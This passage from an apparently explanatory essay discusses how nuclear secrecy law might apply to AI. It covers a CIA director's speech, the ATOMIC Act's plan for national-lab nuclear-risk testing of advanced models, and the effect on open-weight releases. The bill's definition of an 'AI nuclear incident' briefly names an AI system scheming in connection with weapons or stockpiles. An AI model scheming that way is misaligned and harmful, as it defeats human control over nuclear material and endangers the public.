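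At a conference in Washington at the end of June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe made a similar comparison, likening the abilities of the most advanced models to digital nuclear weapons. *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian account of the speech, reports that Ratcliffe supported strict control because rivals might steal American models and use them against the United States, but it mentions no proposal to classify models or make AI research secret by default. Protecting a company's weights from theft is a much more modest aim than born secrecy, and the company usually shares it.

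The closest thing to a nuclear rule for AI is the ATOMIC Act, a bill on testing sponsored by Representatives Celeste Maloy of Utah and Sara Jacobs of California. According to KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (August 2026), researchers at the Department of Energy's national laboratories would test advanced models for nuclear risks before the public could use them, and would plan how to deal with any they found. The bill applies to developers that have invested $2 billion in AI over five years or used a very large amount of computing power. It defines advanced AI using a figure of 10^26 operations. KSL reports this as a rate per second, but it is almost certainly a total, as in the January 2025 export rule.

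The bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes the generation of Restricted Data, help with acquiring a nuclear weapon, loss of control over nuclear material, and scheming by an AI system in connection with weapons or stockpiles. The bill would therefore build on the born-secret category without extending it to AI research or to weights in general. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio said that the bill was about research and did not put guardrails on the technology.

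For open models, the bill would address one of the main gaps in Zhang and Henderson's argument. A developer without cleared staff has no reliable way to learn whether its model produces Restricted Data, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the developer knew. If a national laboratory told the developer that the model did, and the developer published the weights anyway, it could hardly claim it had no reason to expect harm. So although the bill only requires testing, it could make the old secrecy law much easier to enforce.
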